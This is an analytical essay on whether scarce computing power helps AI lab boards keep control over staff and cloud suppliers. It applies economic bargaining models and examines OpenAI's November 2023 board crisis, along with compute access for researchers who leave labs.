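Boards can also lose control of decisions when staff have no outside offers and the provider makes no demands. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the usual source for the distinction between formal and real authority, attributes this loss of control to differences in information, not to scarce resources. A superior who knows less than a subordinate but broadly trusts the subordinate's aims will usually approve whatever the subordinate proposes, for fear of choosing something worse.

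In their model, a board has probability E of learning enough to judge a decision, and an executive has probability e. If the board is informed, it picks the option it prefers. If only the executive is informed, the executive's proposal goes through. The executive therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)·e. If part-time directors understand 20% of the decisions and the executive understands 90%, this probability is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If the directors came to understand 60%, it would fall to 36%. The fall would be larger still because executives in the model look for fewer ideas when they expect the board to overrule them.

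Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both increase a subordinate's real authority. When a product will soon be obsolete, delaying it for an investigation takes up much of its useful life, so superiors investigate only briefly. AI models become obsolete quickly, and each extra week of testing shortens a new model's lead. More chips would not solve this problem, and might make it worse by giving the same few directors more projects to judge.

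One of the paper's footnotes describes a useful exception. A superior may know that one of the available choices is worse than doing nothing, but not know which. The superior can then refuse to approve any proposal until the subordinate provides verifiable evidence that it is not the harmful one. A safety policy that defaults to "no release without evidence" follows the same logic. It lets poorly informed directors keep some real authority, but only if they can check the evidence.

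The basic model leaves out resignations because the superior's choice is never bad enough to make the subordinate leave. Aghion and Tirole say that an exit option would arise naturally if the superior's preferred choice could impose a substantial loss on the subordinate. The staff calculation above adds such a loss. The two theories also interact, because subordinates whose aims differ sharply from the board's may withhold information that would help it overrule them. If scarcity keeps unwilling researchers at a lab, the board may have to rely on them for the test results that would justify a delay.

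### What a supplier can demand

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains how a business partner can become vulnerable after signing a contract. In its example, a printer installs a press for a publisher at an agreed $5,500 a day, when the best offer from anyone else is $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can find excuses to pay less, and the printer loses money by leaving unless the new price falls below $3,500. The printer therefore has $2,000 a day at risk. Economists call this kind of pressure hold-up.

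The printer can also put pressure on the publisher. A newspaper has to come out tomorrow, so if no other press is available, the printer can demand more money by falsely claiming a breakdown or high maintenance costs. Klein and colleagues think this may be the more realistic danger. They observe that newspaper publishers generally owned their presses, while book publishers, who plan further ahead and can use presses anywhere in the country, generally did not. A lab that answers customers' questions all day is in a similar position to the newspaper publisher, while a lab whose training run can wait a month is more like the book publisher.

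Suppose a lab is worth 100 with its present cloud provider and 60 with the next best. The provider can extract concessions worth up to 40, because the lab would rather concede 39 than leave. If another provider appears with which the lab would be worth 90, the limit falls to 10.

Those concessions could be higher prices or a change in the lab's decisions. Say the directors would give up 25 to keep a rule that delays releases. With the poor substitute, they drop the rule if the supplier insists, since they would lose 40 by leaving. With the good substitute, they refuse and leave if they have to. Raising prices also uses up the supplier's leverage. If it has already raised its price by 30 and its competitor hasn't, it has only 10 left to use against the rule. A profit-seeking supplier may well prefer the higher price to a change in the rule.

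Market concentration is an unreliable measure of this gap. Klein and colleagues stress that hold-up can occur even in a market with many suppliers and free entry, because the customer has already adapted to one of them. A lab that has written its software for one company's chips may need months to switch, even if several others are willing to supply it. A seller with a near-monopoly has little hold-up power over a customer that has made no such investment, though it can still charge a high price from the start.

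The supplier also has something to lose. Organisation scholars have studied this mutual dependence since *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978), which argued that outside organisations constrain what managers can do. In this approach, usually called resource dependence theory, one organisation has power over another to the extent that the other needs what it controls, and two organisations can have power over each other.

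Suppose the provider earns 30 more from this lab than it would from the next customer for the same chips. Cutting the lab off would then cost the lab 40 and the provider 30, so the directors may reasonably doubt that the provider would do it. In a tight market, the next customer is waiting and would pay almost as much, so the provider might lose only 5. Scarcity therefore helps the provider by worsening the lab's alternatives and improving the provider's own.

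Resource dependence theory is less precise than this arithmetic makes it seem. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry 2013) discusses the complaint, citing Pfeffer himself, that the theory had become little more than "an appealing metaphor". Nearly every lab that rents compute depends on its cloud provider, and that dependence predicts little unless we also know the next best alternatives of both the lab and the provider.

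### Scarcity and concentration together

Pfeffer and Salancik treat a resource's availability and its concentration as separate components of control. The table combines the two and gives the likely position of a lab that rents its compute, all else being equal.

| | A few companies hold the spare compute | Many companies hold the spare compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute is scarce | Staff can leave only with the backing of one of the few. The lab can hardly replace its supplier. The board is strong against staff without a backer and weak against the supplier. | Staff struggle to assemble a large cluster. The lab would struggle too, but it can divide its contracts so that no supplier controls most of its compute. This is the board's best position. |
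| Compute is plentiful | Companies with idle chips have reason to court both labs and their staff. The board is weaker against staff, and its position against the supplier depends on whether the others compete for the lab. | Staff with money can leave and the lab can switch. The board has little to fear from suppliers, but it needs loyalty, pay or law to keep its staff. |

The market of late 2026 falls in different cells for different buyers. A frontier lab that wanted to replace its main provider would be close to the top left, while a small team that needs only a few hundred chips had moved towards the bottom right by November. A board could be losing its hold over researchers with modest needs even though its supplier was as hard to replace as before.

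In the top-left cell, the outcome for staff varies because p differs from person to person. Take two researchers at the same lab, with the earlier values of s = 70 and v = 100. No large owner of chips has shown interest in the first, who has p = 0.3 and c = 20, so leaving is worth 10. A hyperscaler offers the second a job with chips and replacement shares, which makes p = 0.98 and c = 5, so leaving is worth 93. The board's rule therefore binds the first researcher but not the second, even though the world's supply of compute is the same in both cases.

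If the company making that offer is also the lab's supplier, the two models combine. Hiring the lab's staff reduces what the supplier loses by ending the relationship. Suppose it would lose 30 in business from the lab but gain a team worth 25. Carrying out the threat would then leave it only 5 worse off. Hiring also solves the problem Hart and Moore identified for a company that doesn't control the lab, because the supplier can make offers to the researchers it values and ignore everyone else. Microsoft was in roughly this position during the OpenAI dispute of November 2023.

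A powerful owner of compute may equally side with the board. It might refuse to house a breakaway group because it values its contract with the lab, or because it shares the directors' worries about a dangerous model. One of its rivals might offer the lab chips at a good price to win the business, raising the value of the lab's next best option from 60 to 90. Concentration makes a few companies' preferences more important, but determining what those preferences are requires evidence about the companies.

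### Repeated dealing, reputation and loyalty

The supplier calculation treats the dispute as a single event, but a provider hopes to sell to the same lab again, and to other labs that are watching. Klein and colleagues consider the threat of losing future business an important protection against breach, because no contract can cover every contingency and lawsuits are expensive. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) is about how markets can make companies keep their promises.

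Suppose a provider could gain 40 once by pressuring a lab, but other customers would then withdraw business worth 15 a year for four years. Ignoring interest, the provider would lose 60, more than it gained, so it should leave the lab alone. If chips were so scarce that only a third of those customers could find another supplier, the loss would fall to 20 and the pressure would be profitable. A provider's concern for its reputation therefore protects a board least when compute is scarcest, which makes the supplier claim somewhat stronger than in the single-dispute model.

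Legal protection may weaken in a similar way. Klein and colleagues note that a printer's threat to remove the press can be credible even if it is illegal and a court might stop it, because even a very short interruption is so costly to a newspaper. A lab with a sound contract might eventually win in court but still decide that it couldn't go without compute until then. But cutting off a lab would also show the provider's other customers that its contracts were unreliable, so the provider would probably choose a quieter method, such as slow delivery or a hard line on renewal.

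Directors can build a reputation. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a patient superior who deals with a series of subordinates can become known for stepping in only on important matters. Staff might accept a rare order to stop from a board with such a record, since they don't expect one every month. But if a board has once withdrawn an order under pressure, staff and suppliers will expect it to give way again. New boards, and boards that have never halted anything, have no record either way.

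Loyalty changes the staff calculation most, and whether it keeps researchers or draws them away depends on whom or what they are loyal to. Hirschman's loyalty is an attachment to the organisation, which makes leaving harder and so raises c. If devotion to the lab's mission raised c from 20 to 35, the threshold in the first example would be 1.05 and no amount of compute would tempt the researcher away. But researchers may be more attached to their colleagues or to a chief executive than to the company. If those people are leaving, staying feels disloyal, and Ram's loyalty led him to follow Pietro out of the watchmaker's. An attachment worth 15 would then reduce c to 5 and the threshold to 0.75, just as the backer's money did.

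## What did the 2023 attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive show?

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but had to take him back within five days. Most of the staff had threatened to leave together, and the company that supplied OpenAI's compute had offered to hire them all. This is close to the worst case for a board in the bargaining models.

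The evidence is unusually good. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), examined both companies' internal documents for its decision on *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, Altman and Microsoft, and the 2026 trial made many private messages and hours of sworn testimony public.

### From the dismissal to the return

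OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were independent. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever had thought for at least a year about proposing Altman's removal, but it was not feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. When that changed, the independent directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

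The four directors other than Altman and Brockman signed Altman's dismissal on Thursday, 16 November. They told him at noon Pacific time the next day, removed Brockman from the board and made Murati interim chief executive. Their public statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard the news from Murati 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, according to the technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents. By Friday night, Brockman, the research leader Jakub Pachocki and a handful of other researchers had resigned. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

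On the morning of Saturday, 18 November, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, texted Altman to say he had an idea. By evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which they could file as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Meanwhile, OpenAI's directors were discussing a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever, who opposed the merger, testified that Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended quickly. He remembered Toner as the merger's strongest supporter on the board, though Marketing AI Institute notes that Toner publicly disputed his account.

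On Sunday, 19 November, negotiations over Altman's return failed. The directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Just before midnight, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday, 20 November, OpenAI's staff published a letter to the board, threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and stepped down themselves. Nearly 600 people had signed by the time Nadella confirmed on the podcast On With Kara Swisher (2023) that Microsoft would take anyone who wanted to come. Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that more than 700 of the 770 staff had signed by evening. The number later passed 750. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever, who had signed Altman's dismissal four days earlier, also signed the letter.

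On Tuesday, 21 November, Scott repeated the job offer in public and promised to match people's pay. Altman negotiated with the old board over a new one while texting possible members' names to Microsoft's executives. OpenAI announced his return at about ten that night. Only one of the four directors, D'Angelo, kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him on the new board.

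### How much of this was Microsoft's doing

The CMA opened its investigation because of these events. British merger law distinguishes material influence, the ability to influence a company's policy, from de facto control, the ability to determine it. Microsoft conceded that it had held material influence since 2019. If its part in Altman's return showed that it had gained de facto control, the CMA could review the partnership as a merger.

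After reading the internal documents, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". It found that the dismissal had nothing to do with the partnership and that Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors afterwards. But it also found that Altman "may not have been reinstated" without Microsoft's active support, meaning its decision to hire him temporarily and offer jobs to his staff. Altman, his executives and the employees also played important roles, in the CMA's view, by organising the letter and threatening to resign.

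These two findings are compatible, since an offer can be necessary for an outcome without being sufficient. But "may not have been" is much weaker than a finding that the board would have won without Microsoft's help. The CMA was also answering a legal question about who could determine OpenAI's commercial policy, so it didn't need to separate the effect of Microsoft's chips from that of its money or the jobs it offered.

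The CMA found that Altman consulted Microsoft on the choice of new directors but that Microsoft's role was not decisive. The messages shown at the trial mostly fit this. GeekWire reports that Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Neither joined the board. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation, who became a director in March 2024. But Summers was appointed even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called him "too risky". Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions, and according to California Insider, Taylor told the court that the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones.

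One message suggests more direct pressure. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports that on Sunday night Altman texted Murati that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo his proposed compromise "doesn't work". But Nadella told Swisher the next day that he hadn't engaged with the board all weekend. Altman had reason to exaggerate Nadella's backing, and Nadella to play it down, so neither account settles whether Nadella pressured the board directly.

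Microsoft had a clear view of how the board should change. Axios' *Microsoft prepares for influx of OpenAI employees* (2023) reported that Nadella was content for Altman to return but required a reconstituted board. When asked in court why none of his candidates had a background in AI safety, he said he hadn't thought safety was the problem and had wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

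### The computing power behind the offer

Microsoft publicly and explicitly promised jobs and matching pay, but its promise of compute was much vaguer. Nadella told Swisher, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data", but he gave no quantity and declined to discuss the new team's funding. He was also trying to reassure customers that Microsoft's products would survive if OpenAI collapsed, which gave him a reason to sound confident. In the most concrete report, a single unnamed source told Axios that Microsoft was readying "training clusters" along with desks and Mac computers.

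The available figures are analysts' estimates. In *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, published by SemiAnalysis on the Monday, Patel and Nishball (2023) estimated that Microsoft would buy more than 400,000 GPUs in 2024. They expected one site in Arizona, intended for OpenAI, to hold more than 75,000 GPUs by the middle of that year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2023 was about 103,000 H100-equivalents. If most of the new GPUs were H100s, a quarter of Microsoft's 2024 purchases would have given the departing staff about as much compute as they had left behind. But those chips would have arrived over a year, and Microsoft also needed them to serve its own customers.

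Microsoft also had few idle chips. Nadella testified that it could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and that supporting OpenAI had taken scarce compute away from Microsoft's own AI teams, according to GeekWire. Holmes and McLaughlin reported in *Microsoft Rations Access to AI Hardware for Internal Teams* that Microsoft had begun rationing compute among those teams before it announced its Office tools based on GPT-4. Microsoft therefore had "spare" compute only in the sense that it could decide who got it next.

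The new team's most likely source of computing capacity was what Microsoft had planned for OpenAI. Patel and Nishball believed Microsoft was on course to deliver more than its contract required and could give the difference to the new team. They thought Microsoft might even recover chips it had already delivered, but they based this on the skill of its lawyers and cited no contract term.

OpenAI would have kept its models, the right to use its own technology, and a contract for computing capacity. The CMA's decision confirms that this contract, which ran to 2030, obliged Microsoft to build a series of supercomputers and OpenAI to buy them. The published version omits their size and delivery dates, so nobody outside the two companies can work out how much capacity Microsoft was free to redirect. OpenAI could not easily have replaced any lost capacity, because Microsoft was its exclusive cloud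 provider. If 700 people had left, a few dozen would have remained to use any machines Microsoft still provided.

Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, which may have been worth as much to the departing team as the chips. Patel and Nishball estimated that the team could continue almost without interruption if it was allowed to use the training data and code stored on Microsoft's servers, and would lose perhaps four to six months if it wasn't. A start-up founded by Altman and Brockman would have lost more than a year, because it would have struggled to get enough compute and would have had to rebuild GPT-4. On these estimates, joining Microsoft would have saved the team at least six months and possibly more than a year, with only part of the saving coming from access to chips.

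There is no public sign that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's supply of compute. Nadella said on the Monday that he was happy to keep working with OpenAI under its existing board, and the CMA's account of Microsoft's actions that week mentions no such threat. The directors may still have worried about a cutoff. Microsoft's executives had discussed the compute relationship in a strategy document in August 2023. The CMA cites this document as evidence of the pressure Microsoft could apply, though the key words are blacked out. Microsoft did openly make offers to OpenAI's staff, which is what one would expect under Hart and Moore's theory from a supplier that cannot dismiss anyone at the lab.

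### Other reasons the board lost

Money is the most obvious alternative explanation. OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at an $86 billion valuation. The investors had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) described the deal as almost certain to fail unless Altman returned. Patel and Nishball put key employees' stakes at more than $10 million each. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that staff stood to lose millions, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023).

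The share sale explains why staff wanted Altman back better than it explains why they would leave for Microsoft, since leaving would also have ended the sale. Microsoft's money made up for that loss. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that the company had put the cost of absorbing the team at about $25 billion, enough to cover pay and unvested equity. That is roughly $32 million for each of the 770 employees, and nearly twice the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to OpenAI. In the exit model, this offer reduced the financial cost of moving, while the promise of compute made it more likely that staff could work afterwards. But Scott publicly promised to match pay only on Tuesday morning, after more than 700 people had signed. Some may have heard about the offer earlier in private.

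The timing of the first departures fits loyalty to Altman and to colleagues as a motive. Brockman, Pachocki and the others who resigned on Friday did so before Microsoft had publicly offered anything, which is good evidence that some people would leave without a promise of chips. However, they were few, and senior enough to expect offers from almost anyone. Most employees posted hearts online in support of Altman on Saturday night, but public support is weaker evidence because it takes little effort and nobody wants to be the only colleague who didn't sign.

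Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter even though they had helped build the case against Altman, so a signature did not always indicate personal loyalty. In court, Sutskever said he had changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he testified, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). He also said he was not worried about losing his equity.

The directors' own conduct explains much of why the attempt failed. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal, but a pattern of behaviour relating to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from screenshots on social media. Altman told the court that he had not been trying to deceive the board. Whoever is right,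 a pattern of many small incidents is hard to explain quickly to 770 people, and the directors made little effort to do so. On Sunday they added only that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

They had also prepared in secret. Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He did not check Murati's information with the other people it concerned. Looking back, he called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and said he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

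Murati could have given the staff an insider's account, and the board seems to have counted on her to do so. She told the directors she would not stay on as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Years later, Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see "which way the wind would blow" without realising that she was the wind. If Murati had told her team what she had told the board, fewer people might have signed. Microsoft's offer would then have mattered less, because fewer people would have been available to accept it.

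Some of those who signed may never have intended to go to Microsoft. According to DailyAI's summary of the same interviews, current and former employees described Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic, and one former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Others were reportedly prepared to leave OpenAI but preferred to join other AI start-ups. These accounts are anonymous and came two weeks after the staff had won, when it was easy to play down the risk.

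If the reports are right, they weaken the idea that people signed because they wanted Microsoft's chips. The chips may still have mattered, because a bluff has to be plausible to work. A threat by 700 people to join several small companies, each short of compute, would have been less believable than a threat to join one company that said it had a place for everyone.

### If nobody had offered them computing power

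Other companies with large amounts of compute wanted the same people, so removing Microsoft from the story is not enough to answer this question. Murati asked Nadella on Monday morning for a public show of support so that OpenAI wouldn't "lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, founder of xAI. Nadella testified that he shared this worry and also feared that Altman and Brockman would start a new company, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. It is unknown whether Google or xAI would have hired hundreds of people together. Salesforce was also recruiting, but it was not a hyperscaler.

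If no large owner of compute had made an offer, the few who resigned on Friday would presumably still have gone. Many others would have had to choose between staying under a chief executive they didn't want and joining a start-up that might need more than a year to catch up. Fewer would probably have signed a promise to leave, and the directors would have had more reason to wait. But staff could still have stayed and refused to cooperate, because the share sale would still have been in danger and the board would still have explained itself badly. A refusal to work by 700 people might have damaged OpenAI almost as much as their departure.

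The offer could also have changed what the directors stood to gain by holding out. At least some of them were apparently willing to lose the company. Murati texted Altman that the board members "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want Altman's "hand on agi". Sutskever testified that when executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed, Toner answered that this would be consistent with the mission.

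If the staff had left with nowhere to get chips, the board would have lost the company but slowed Altman's work by a year or more. With Microsoft's offer in place, Altman would have continued outside the nonprofit's control, with most of the same people, a licence to the same technology and perhaps the same supercomputers. Refusing to give way would then have achieved very little, even for a director who put the mission above the company's survival. This is an inference from the directors' reported aims. Sutskever said he reversed because of the danger to OpenAI, but the published testimony is much less clear about why the other three agreed.

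This is probably the best argument that compute mattered in November 2023, and it depends as much on the licence as on the chips. Microsoft offered both at once, together with jobs and about $25 billion, so the case cannot show how much each contributed. The conditions were also unusually bad for a board. The directors were inexperienced, their chief executive was popular, a large share sale was weeks away, and Microsoft was both OpenAI's supplier and its largest investor, and was willing to hire its staff. In their reported comments, employees talked about Altman, their shares and the company's survival, and hardly mentioned access to chips.

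The case shows that a large owner of compute can help to defeat a board without a seat or a vote on it. It is much weaker evidence that the directors would have won if compute had been scarcer. A better test would be a case in which researchers who had plenty of money but no cloud provider behind them left a lab.

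## Can researchers and founders who leave a lab get enough computing power?

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later. SSI raised $1 billion by September and reportedly another $2 billion by April 2025, when Google's cloud business announced that it was selling SSI access to TPUs. Within a year of leaving, Sutskever had money and access to a hyperscaler's chips without having to work for the hyperscaler. But few researchers can raise $3 billion on their reputation, and those who try and fail get much less publicity, so the well-known cases probably make leaving look easier than it is.

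Besides founding a new lab, a researcher who leaves can join a rival lab, move to a company that owns compute, or continue working with far fewer chips.

### Joining a company that already has the chips

An individual researcher who leaves a lab can usually get compute fastest by joining another frontier lab. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and complained that his team had struggled to get compute. He joined Anthropic about two weeks later. California law makes such moves easier because it voids most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. The new employer still decides which projects get chips, so this works best for people whose plans match its own.

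Partnerships between labs and cloud providers may leave departing researchers and founders with fewer sources of computing power. FTC staff listed two possible effects to watch. The partnerships could reduce the supply of engineers available to other companies, and they could influence whether a cloud provider limits compute for its partner's competitors. The staff did not find that either had happened.

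Teams have also moved. In March 2024 Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection, went to Microsoft. In June David Luan and several colleagues left Adept for Amazon, and in August Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Character.AI for Google. In each case the hyperscaler hired the people and licensed the start-up's technology without buying the company.

Inflection and Adept seem to have had more trouble paying for compute year after year than getting chips, so a shortage of chips does not explain all three moves. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and was assembling a cluster of 22,000 H100s, a huge number for a start-up, but its chatbot earned little. Adept said it would have had to spend a lot of attention on raising money to keep building its own large models.

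Character.AI is the case most relevant to labs' internal rules. Shazeer and De Freitas left Google in 2021, reportedly because it would not release a chatbot they had built there, citing its standards for safety and fairness. They founded Character.AI, released a chatbot and attracted millions of users, so Google's caution did not keep that kind of product off the market. Three years after leaving, they were back at Google, and Character.AI said it would make more use of other companies' models. They could get enough compute to release the kind of chatbot Google had held back, but staying at the frontier on their own was much harder.

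### Founding a new lab

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic, and raised $124 million in their first funding round. They had trained an early version of their model, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023. Anthropic has said that it held the model back partly to avoid speeding up competition, so a lack of compute explains at most part of the delay. The founders left OpenAI before ChatGPT was released, when far fewer companies were competing for chips.

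Staying at the frontier cost much more. By January 2025, according to FTC staff figures, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google had invested $2.55 billion. Such partnerships generally required the lab to spend a large part of the money on the investor's cloud services. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI when it depended on Microsoft, came to depend on Amazon and Google.

Mira Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and launched Thinking Machines in February 2025. She raised $2 billion that summer from investors including Nvidia. The company's first product, released in October, helps customers adapt open-weight models, which takes far less compute than training a frontier model. In January 2026 two of its co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI.

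Reflection AI, which former Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, has the clearest published price for computing power. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, reports that the company will pay SpaceX $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, about $6.3 billion in total, to rent Nvidia GB300 chips in Memphis. Nvidia invested around $800 million in Reflection the year before, enough to cover just over five months of rent.

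At $11 an hour, the reduced price that SpaceX reportedly charged Anthropic for Blackwell chips, Reflection's $150 million a month would rent roughly 19,000 chips, equivalent to about 47,000 H100s. At $6.62, SemiAnalysis's early-December price for a B200, it would rent about 31,000 chips, equivalent to 78,000 H100s. Reflection would then have between 45% and 75% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2023, but less than 5% of what OpenAI had two years later. For a price that would have seemed unreasonable three years ago, a well-funded group can now rent roughly the compute that a leading lab had then.

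| People who left | Source of compute | Reported money | Time taken | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | Rented, later mainly from Google and Amazon | $124 million at first, then over $10 billion from the two hyperscalers | About two years to a public model | Spend much of the hyperscalers' money on their cloud services |
| SSI's founders | Google's TPUs, rented | $3 billion raised | Under a year to the agreement with Google | Google's parent company reportedly became an investor |
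| Thinking Machines' founders | Rented | $2 billion raised | Eight months from launch to first product | Nvidia became a shareholder |
| Reflection AI's founders | Rented from SpaceX | $150 million a month | About two years from founding to this contract | After three months, either side can leave at 90 days' notice |
| Inflection's leaders | Microsoft's own | About $650 million to Inflection | Almost none | Work for Microsoft |
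| Adept's leaders | Amazon's own | Undisclosed | Almost none | Work for Amazon |
| Character.AI's founders | Google's own | About $2.7 billion to Character.AI | Almost none | Work for Google |

The founders who stayed independent mostly needed more time and money to get chips, while those who joined a hyperscaler got them quickly but gave up control. Reflection's contract with SpaceX runs to 2029, but either company can end it on three months' notice. That lets Reflection leave for a better offer, but it also makes its independence less secure than the contract's length suggests, because SpaceX runs a competing lab.

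### Whether the new home has stricter rules

People who leave a lab do not necessarily end up with weaker mission constraints. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start and added the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. But its structure is not obviously stricter than the one its founders left, because a nonprofit board controlled their former company outright, while Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

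SSI made a more demanding promise, to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. If it keeps this promise, it will face less commercial pressure than any of the larger labs, but its announcement named no outside body that could hold the founders to it. Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation too, but its investors reportedly accepted terms that give Murati the deciding vote on the board, which she could use to protect the company's mission or to abandon it. Reflection builds open-weight models, which no board can recall once people have downloaded them.

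The moves to hyperscalers also differed in whether they put people under weaker or stricter rules. Suleyman's team moved to a company with a weaker legal commitment, since Inflection was a public benefit corporation and Microsoft is not. Shazeer and De Freitas probably returned to stricter rules than they had set for themselves at Character.AI, a small company built on releasing quickly, because Google by then had a published policy on the dangers of frontier models.

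Only a few of these people are known to have left because of a lab's rules. Leike and Anthropic's founders wanted more emphasis on safety, while Character.AI's founders wanted fewer restrictions on release. People on both sides could get compute, which suggests that its owners, at least in these cases, cared mainly about talent and revenue rather than how cautious the people were.

### Can skill make up for missing chips?

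If a group leaves a lab and has only a tenth of the compute it had there, how far its skill can make up the difference depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and compute. This measures how much producers shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If researchers' wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, and labs respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions.

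A common formula for research effort F is

F = [γ·K^r + (1 − γ)·L^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

where K is research compute, L is the number of researchers and γ is the weight on compute. The table gives both inputs equal weight, an assumption made only for illustration, and shows the group's research effort as a percentage of the lab's.

| σ | Same researchers, a tenth of the compute | Twice the researchers, a tenth of the compute | Limit with any number of researchers |
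|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 82% | None |
| 0.7 | 24% | 28% | 50% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The highest and lowest values of σ are close to the two estimates of Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers, compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline model, in which research needs a certain amount of raw compute, gives a σ of 2.58, which means that skill is a good replacement for chips. Their other model, in which research needs experiments close in size to the frontier model, gives −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so skill would hardly replace chips at all.

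The models give different results because raw compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive as AI models grew. Labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. That looks like labs substituting compute for researchers if compute was getting cheaper, but like a lack of alternatives if experiments were getting more expensive.

Neither estimate is solid. The baseline model has better data, but its result changed when Whitfill and Wu added training compute, which they note should not happen if the model is correct. In one check, they calculated compute prices differently and the baseline estimate fell to 0.89, slightly on the complements side. They also had to assume that, every year, every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training. An error in that ratio would not matter if the true ratio was constant,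 but if it changed over time, the frontier-experiments estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

No newer estimate has settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 review by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and says it is unclear whether experiments need more compute as frontier models grow. It suggests that labs give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare the results. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

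Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers a similar question: what would happen if labs suddenly had abundant AI labour? Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said experiments were already backlogged waiting for compute. This supports the view that skill and compute are complements, although researchers who queue for chips every week may overstate that constraint. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's comparison with American manufacturing, where one estimate of σ between labour and capital is 0.7. Manufacturing is a weak guide to AI research, but the middle row of the table shows how much even moderate complementarity would limit a group with few chips.

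Sutskever has argued that a smaller lab can still have enough compute for research. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had used no more than 64 GPUs for any experiment. He also said that larger labs spend much of their compute on serving customers, so SSI was less far behind in research than its size suggested. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his argument could hold under Whitfill and Wu's second model, which includes a factor for how well researchers can predict large-scale results from small experiments. If a departing group could make reliable predictions from experiments a tenth of the size, it could fully make up for having a tenth of the chips.

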